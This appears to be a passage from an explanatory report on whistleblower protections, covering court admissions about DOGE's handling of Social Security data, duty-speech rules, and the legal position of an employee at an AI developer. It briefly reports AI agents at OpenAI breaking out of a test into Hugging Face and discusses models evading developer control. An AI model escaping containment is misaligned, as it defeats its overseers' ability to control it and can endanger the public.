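The government made its most important admissions in a lawsuit that Borges had not brought. Unions and a retirees' group had sued in February 2025 to keep DOGE away from SSA's records, and a federal judge in Maryland issued a temporary restraining order on 20 March. Four days later SSA certified under oath that it had revoked the DOGE team's access. On 16 January 2026 the Justice Department filed a "Notice of Corrections to the Record". In *Bonus 203*, the law professor Steve Vladeck counted six material misrepresentations that the notice corrected, five from SSA declarations and one from a Justice Department brief.

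Several of the admissions were serious:

- From 7 to 17 March 2025, DOGE staff shared data through links on Cloudflare, an outside service that SSA had not approved for storing its data. emptywheel's *Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson Told You So* (2026) quotes this passage and adds that SSA had not asked Cloudflare what the staff sent or whether the company still had it.
- A DOGE employee sent an encrypted file outside the agency. SSA believed that it held names and addresses of about 1,000 people.
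- One team member signed a "Voter Data Agreement" with an advocacy group that hoped to overturn election results in certain states. He sent it to the group on 24 March, according to the passage quoted by Lambert (2026), in *DOGE Worker at SSA Signed Agreement With Group*.
- DOGE staff still had access to some data after the judge had blocked it, as the Office of Rep. Larson's *Government investigating new claims DOGE misused Social Security data* reports.

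SSA had also referred two employees to the Office of Special Counsel over possible violations of the Hatch Act, which restricts political activity by federal employees. The agency was guarded about the court order, describing uses of data that were "potentially outside of SSA policy and/or noncompliant" (quoted in Law360's *SSA To Court*, 2026).

The admissions in the filing support a secondary claim in GAP's letter, that DOGE staff regained access after the restraining order, though they do not establish every detail of it. They do not confirm Borges's main allegation, about the NUMIDENT copy, because they concern events in March 2025 and officials approved the copy in June and July. They do make that allegation more believable, because they show the same team moving data outside the agency's controls and SSA failing to notice for months. *What Did DOGE Do With Your Data?*, by American Oversight,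 a group that sues for government records, goes too far in saying that the filing "seemingly confirmed" Borges's allegations.

The plaintiffs immediately used the notice, telling the federal appeals court in a letter that the misstatements bore directly on the government's appeal. Democracy Forward (2026), a legal organisation, published the letter. The Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the Senate Finance Committee (2026) jointly questioned Bisignano on 27 January. He replied on 10 February that protecting personal information was "a top priority".

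Two more whistleblower complaints followed, though neither proves what happened to the cloud copy. American Oversight describes one, under investigation in March 2026, which alleged that a former DOGE engineer told colleagues he had copied NUMIDENT and a file of death records onto a thumb drive to use at a new private employer. The other, in June, alleged that DOGE planned to add 2.7 million people to SSA's list of the dead to trigger immigration enforcement.

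In July, Senators Sheldon Whitehouse and Ron Wyden told Bisignano that SSA's answers over 14 months had been unresponsive or "later disproved by SSA's own admissions". *Senators push Bisignano on DOGE's SSA moves after 'inadequate responses'* (Bracken, 2026) reports that in January, days before the court filing, SSA had assured them that its data were secure. American Oversight sued in November 2026 for emails about NUMIDENT, cloud environments and risk assessments. More than 14 months after GAP's letter, the public still did not know who had used the copy or whether it was secure.

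### When finding faults is the job

Borges's position also exposed him to the stricter rule on duty speech, meaning disclosures made as part of the job. Most federal whistleblowers can show that a disclosure contributed to the action against them by proving that a manager knew of it and acted soon afterwards. The burden of proof then passes to the agency. An employee under the duty speech rule must also prove a retaliatory motive before the agency has to prove anything.

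Congress narrowed the rule in 2017 to employees whose "principal job function" is to "regularly investigate and disclose wrongdoing". According to Midpage, a legal research service, the Board held in *Salazar* in 2022 that an employee whose main work was something else was entitled to the ordinary test. The following year the Board took a broader view in the case of Kim Farrington, an aviation safety inspector who had warned in 2003 that an airline had not trained flight attendants properly. The Board ruled against her, relying heavily on her job description to find that all her disclosures, including those to a separate accident investigation agency, were part of her normal duties.

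Devine argued Farrington's appeal, telling the court that the Board had stretched duty speech "to cover virtually all communications permissible in a job description", according to Fed Circuit Blog (2025). The government's lawyer answered that Farrington's reports were too vague to qualify as protected disclosures, and that the administrative judge had properly examined her principal job function. The Federal Circuit upheld the Board's decision without giving reasons in *Farrington v. Department of Transportation* (2025), and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in November 2025. In *Brief of Amici Curiae Senators Charles Grassley and Ron Wyden* (2025), the two senators had urged the justices to take it, arguing that the Board never found that investigating and disclosing wrongdoing was Farrington's principal function, and that even employees covered by the rule should keep the ordinary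 burdens of proof.

In March 2026 Devine said that a recent Board decision had "canceled normal whistleblower rights" for everyone whose job description allows them to act on the problems they find. Government Executive's *New bills would extend whistleblower protections to more feds* (2026) quotes him without naming the decision, which was probably *Farrington*. If so, he overstated its effect. The Board's order is nonprecedential, so it isn't binding in later cases. The appeals court gave no reasons, so it may have accepted the government's other argument. *Salazar* remains the better authority. Agencies and judges may still follow *Farrington*'s method, which is a danger because almost any technical job description mentions reporting problems.

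For Borges, the distinction would matter most for his internal reports. GAP wrote that he made them "in accordance with his statutory responsibilities" as chief data officer. This helped show that he knew the subject, but it also made it easier for SSA to call the reports duty speech. Borges has a good reply under *Salazar*, because a chief data officer's principal function is to manage data. His letter of 26 August is even less open to that objection, because writing to four congressional committees through an outside lawyer was not part of his normal duties.

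On 16 March 2026, Grassley and Wyden introduced a bill to fix this problem, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4100* (2026). It would delete the special test and add duty speech to the list of circumstances that do not disqualify a disclosure from protection. Inspectors and auditors would then have to prove no more than other federal employees do. GAP endorsed the bill. PolicySoup's tracking page, *Clarify whistleblower protections for duty speech disclosures*, lists it as in committee.

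Even with the ordinary test, an employee needs a Board that can decide the case. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workers Stymied as Civil Service Board Punts Complaints* (2026), the Board had only two members in April 2026, and in about 40% of appeals from its judges' decisions, one of them stepped aside, leaving too few to rule.

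## What an employee of an AI developer could expect

No public report identifies a GAP client who worked for an AI developer, although GAP keeps some clients' names private. GAP's known work on AI is advocacy. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) quotes Dana Gold as warning in 2024 that technology workers at privately held companies such as OpenAI were "very vulnerable legally". She pointed to a 2022 law that requires companies to report certain cyber incidents but does not protect employees who help enforce it. She thought a legislative fix was unlikely and suggested that the industry adopt professional ethics standards like those of engineers, lawyers and doctors.

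Senators of both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act the following year. GAP joined more than 20 other organisations in urging Congress to pass it, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office. GAP also supports a campaign asking AI developers to publish their whistleblowing policies, which the AI Whistleblower Initiative describes in *AI Companies*. When the campaign began in July 2025, OpenAI was the only frontier company that had done so, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (2025). Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that Anthropic later prepared to publish its own policy.

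AIWI, which directs AI insiders to sources of help, says that GAP "does not have a strong background in tech or AI whistleblowing". It recommends GAP to people whose questions are mainly legal, and lists cases with no legal dimension as outside GAP's scope. That could be a problem for someone whose employer is doing something dangerous but legal.

### A warning with no broken law

A hypothetical researcher in California tests models at a large, privately held developer. She believes that the test environment cannot contain the model. She has told nobody outside the company and cannot name a law that it has broken.

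Something similar happened at OpenAI. In July 2026, its agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Months earlier, two employees had warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing, according to a letter from 20 House Democrats. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the executives said the tests had to move at that speed to keep releases on schedule.

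The researcher would fill in GAP's intake form on her own computer and send no documents. If she wrote only that the tests were dangerous, GAP might see an important public issue but no legal claim. She would have a better chance if she also explained what the company had promised about its testing, and to whom.

The most useful promise is probably one the developer has made in public. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes that these commitments are legally binding and that each violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million. If the developer commits in its framework to isolating models during testing and then doesn't do so, the researcher has found a violation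 of the law after all. A violation would be much harder to show if the framework were vaguely worded.

### The nondisclosure agreement

A lawyer would next read her employment contract, confidentiality agreement and equity documents. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes how OpenAI pressed departing employees in 2024 to accept very broad nondisclosure and nondisparagement terms or lose their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher there, put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign. OpenAI apologised after press coverage and promised not to enforce the terms. An anonymous complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), made public that July, challenged OpenAI's agreements as illegal restrictions on reporting to federal authorities, according to *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (Kohn,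 Kohn & Colapinto, 2024).

An agreement of this kind cannot lawfully stop every disclosure. SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids companies from using confidentiality agreements to keep people from reporting possible securities violations to the SEC. SB 53 forbids contracts that block the disclosures it protects. A federal trade secrets law also gives immunity to anyone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or government official, but only for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law. Since the researcher doesn't yet suspect a violation, she should first describe the problem to GAP in general terms and leave out technical detail until a lawyer has identified a possible violation.

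Even an unenforceable agreement can frighten people into silence. Bullock and Arnold point out that the threat of a lawsuit may deter an employee who would eventually win it.

### Whom she could tell

SB 53 protects only employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who tests models for dangerous behaviour probably qualifies, while a product engineer who noticed the same behaviour might not. Federal law on duty speech, by contrast, makes it harder for employees to win if their job is to find faults.

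The researcher would need reasonable cause to believe one of two things. The first is that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve particular conduct, such as a model helping to create a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. A model that escapes a test has arguably evaded control, but the researcher would still have to explain how the escape could cause harm on that scale.

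She could instead report that the developer had violated SB 53, for example by ignoring its own framework. This would probably be the safer claim because it does not have to meet the catastrophic threshold.

She could take either concern to a manager, to a colleague on the safety side with authority to investigate or correct the problem, to California's Attorney General or to a federal authority. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and give the person who made the report monthly updates. GAP's usual advice to start inside the company therefore suits SB 53 well. But the law does not name Congress, and a lawyer would have to argue that a congressional committee is a "federal authority". GAP could not safely copy the approach it took for Borges, because a separate federal statute protected what he told Congress.

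Securities law might help if the developer had misled its investors. Even a private company may have committed fraud if it lied to investors about the security of its testing. A whistleblower has federal protection against retaliation if she reports the fraud to the SEC, but not if she tells only her manager. If she reports to the SEC and the sanctions exceed $1 million, she may also receive 10 to 30 percent of the money collected. This route looks less promising than it once did. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), written by a law firm for companies, reports that SEC awards fell to $60 million in fiscal year 2025 and that the agency had brought only one AI-related fraud case under its current leadership.

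### Reporters and outside experts

Neither SB 53 nor California's general whistleblower law protects a disclosure to a journalist. Yet most of the anonymous disclosures about AI companies that AIWI collected from 2025 and 2026 reached the public mainly through the press. GAP could speak to a reporter for the researcher, which might hide her name, but this would not change her obligations under the contract. A lawyer who passes on confidential information with her permission is disclosing it on her behalf.

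GAP's "information matchmaking" carries the same risk, since advocacy groups and independent scientists are not permitted recipients either. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026 for what it called a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company had reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the AI safety group Redwood Research. OpenAI says it dismissed them for breaking its rules on sensitive information, but the researchers deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company. The House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three had shared and why that was a fireable offence.

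If the researchers are right, OpenAI's stated reason for firing them was false, which would help them in court. They would still need to show that they made a protected disclosure, and messages to an outside safety group probably do not count as one. Any warnings they gave their own managers would be a better basis for a claim.

### If the company dismissed her

If the researcher reported the problem internally and the company then fired her, SB 53 would give her much the same favourable burdens of proof that most federal employees have. She could also recover attorney fees if she won.

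California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, uses the same burdens of proof. It protects employees who report violations of law internally or to a government agency, as LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (2025) explains. It applies to every employee, including those whose job is to make such reports, but it does not protect warnings about dangers that break no law.

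Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's company xAI, sued in June 2026, alleging that a co-founder had fired him the previous September, just before he was due to present on AI safety to the company's leaders. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), Kim claims in the lawsuit that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts", from discrimination to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. He is trying to bring his safety warnings within California law by presenting them as warnings about illegal conduct. A court may not accept this argument, because predicting that a company will break the law is different from reporting that it has. Kim could not rely on SB 53, which took effect after his dismissal.

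The company would also offer another reason for the dismissal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. The researcher could better answer such a defence with a dated record of who knew about her warning and when. But if her contract requires arbitration, she might have to present that record to a private arbitrator, as Cristina Balan did in her dispute with Tesla.

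GAP's lawyers are not admitted in California, so she would need a local lawyer for a lawsuit there.

### How other facts would change her position

If the researcher had reasonable cause to believe that the developer was breaking a law, section 1102.5 would protect a report to her manager or a government agency. She would not need to work in safety or show that anyone might die. This change in the facts would help her most under California law, so a lawyer would spend time comparing the developer's conduct with its framework, contracts and statements to investors.

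New York's section 740 protects an employee who reasonably believes that an employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the activity is legal. The employee must normally make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body. Sayidali and colleagues describe New York as the exception, since most states protect only reports of legal violations.

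Employees of Google and Meta can use the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which covers listed companies and many of their subsidiaries. It protects employees who report fraud against shareholders and some related offences, so the researcher would have to link the unsafe tests to something the company had told investors. She could report to a supervisor, a federal agency or any member of Congress, which would restore one of GAP's preferred channels. The Act also overrides agreements to arbitrate claims brought under it, but she would have only 180 days to file a complaint with the Labor Department.

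**Contract work.** The researcher would lose most of her protection in California if she worked as an independent contractor, unless a court decided that she was really an employee. New York's law does cover independent contractors. In Pasdar's case, Devine thought that a consultant had no whistleblower rights.

Her position would be much stronger if she were an employee and the developer held a federal contract connected with the unsafe tests. Federal law protects contractors' employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety related to such a contract, and it lets them tell members of Congress and inspectors general. Some AI developers have had large government contracts, such as Anthropic's $200 million contract with the Pentagon. She would have difficulty showing that tests of a general-purpose model related to a particular contract. Congress may soon change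 the rules for contractors. Newsroom America reports that the Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act was on the House floor list on 30 November 2026.

### A federal technologist's AI case

A federal employee can object to a badly designed AI system without proving that it is dangerous or illegal. Santiago (2026), in *Veterans Affairs loses bid to block whistleblower who exposed flawed AI tool*, describes a technologist who joined the Department of Veterans Affairs in October 2020 to help shorten the wait for disability benefits. The department expected an AI tool to save three to five days per decision. He analysed 716,000 claims and found that the tool slowed processing by five days on average, and by nine weeks in complicated cases.

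He told his supervisor and published a blog post that the department had approved. The department then released a new version that used the same underlying classifier. He complained to the chief technology officer in May 2021. The chief technology officer later recommended ending his contract, and the next day, in July, the department withdrew the tool because it probably did not reduce waiting times. The department removed him on 7 July, with a performance rating of "Fully Successful".

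The Merit Systems Protection Board dismissed his appeal without considering its merits. On 22 September 2026 the Federal Circuit reversed that decision, holding that he had made detailed and plausible allegations of gross mismanagement. His case can now continue, but the court did not decide whether the department retaliated against him. It took him more than five years to get that far. Santiago's account does not mention GAP.

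An employee of a private AI company with the same evidence would probably have no whistleblower claim. A tool that delays paperwork is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and selling or using a poor product is often legal. Federal employment law includes "gross mismanagement" as a category, but SB 53 and section 1102.5 have no equivalent.

### What Congress has proposed

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would give the hypothetical researcher a federal claim without requiring her to identify a law that had been broken. It would protect reports of a developer's failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, and reports of security weaknesses that could let outsiders steal a model. She could report internally or to the government. The bill would also stop employers from using contracts to waive these rights or force disputes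 into arbitration.

According to Bullock and Arnold, the bill would not protect her if she went to a reporter or a watchdog group, and it probably would not protect her if she warned of highly speculative future harms. The first limit protects trade secrets, which employees could otherwise pass to a competitor in the name of safety. It would also keep GAP from using the press as freely for her as it can for a federal client. The bill would probably not have protected the three OpenAI researchers for their contacts with Greenblatt. The second limit might matter less, since an engineer who can show how a particular test environment would fail is describing something specific.

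Sayidali and colleagues consider the bill the strongest proposal so far, but argue that neither it nor the other proposals address all the pressures that keep AI insiders quiet. They want Congress to adopt more measures from existing whistleblower laws.

The bill, S. 1792, has progressed slowly. The Senate referred it to its health, education, labour and pensions committee on 15 May 2025 (U.S. Congress, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). In June 2026 Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons offered nearly identical language as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues say the amendment extends protection to contractors, although Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, reads the original bill as already covering independent contractors. A third proposal, the draft Great American AI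 Act, is a broad bipartisan AI bill that includes whistleblower protections, which Sayidali and colleagues praise with more reservations.

By mid-October, the House had passed its defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its own version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). As of early December, there was no sign that any of the three AI proposals had become law.

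### Other sources of help

An AI researcher who approached GAP would also have reason to contact other groups. Whistleblower Aid, a nonprofit law group, represented the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen, and about half its cases involve technology, according to AIWI's *Whistleblower Aid*. Psst offers free legal help and an encrypted "safe" where workers can leave information to be matched with a colleague's. It received about 100 requests for support in its first year, according to GIJN's *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers*. The LASST fund specialises in AI safety and pays legal expenses, according to AIWI's *AI Whistleblower Defense Grants*.

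| Organisation | Cost to the client | Anonymous first contact | Technology experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAP | Reduced fees, or free for some clients | No | Some cases, but no specialism in AI |
| Whistleblower Aid | Free, except for a small share of any SEC award | Yes | About half its cases |
| Psst | Free, with grants for legal and living costs | Yes | Focuses on technology and government |
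| LASST | Free advice, with grants for legal costs only | Yes | Specialises in AI safety |

The researcher in the example would do better to contact LASST or Psst before GAP. She could describe the problem to either without giving her name, and would be less likely to have to explain how AI testing works. GAP would be more useful if she needed to approach Congress or faced a long retaliation case. AIWI estimates that legal fees in such cases commonly run from $20,000 to $200,000. LASST can pay lawyers outside its own staff, so a grant might cover the California lawyer she would need alongside GAP.
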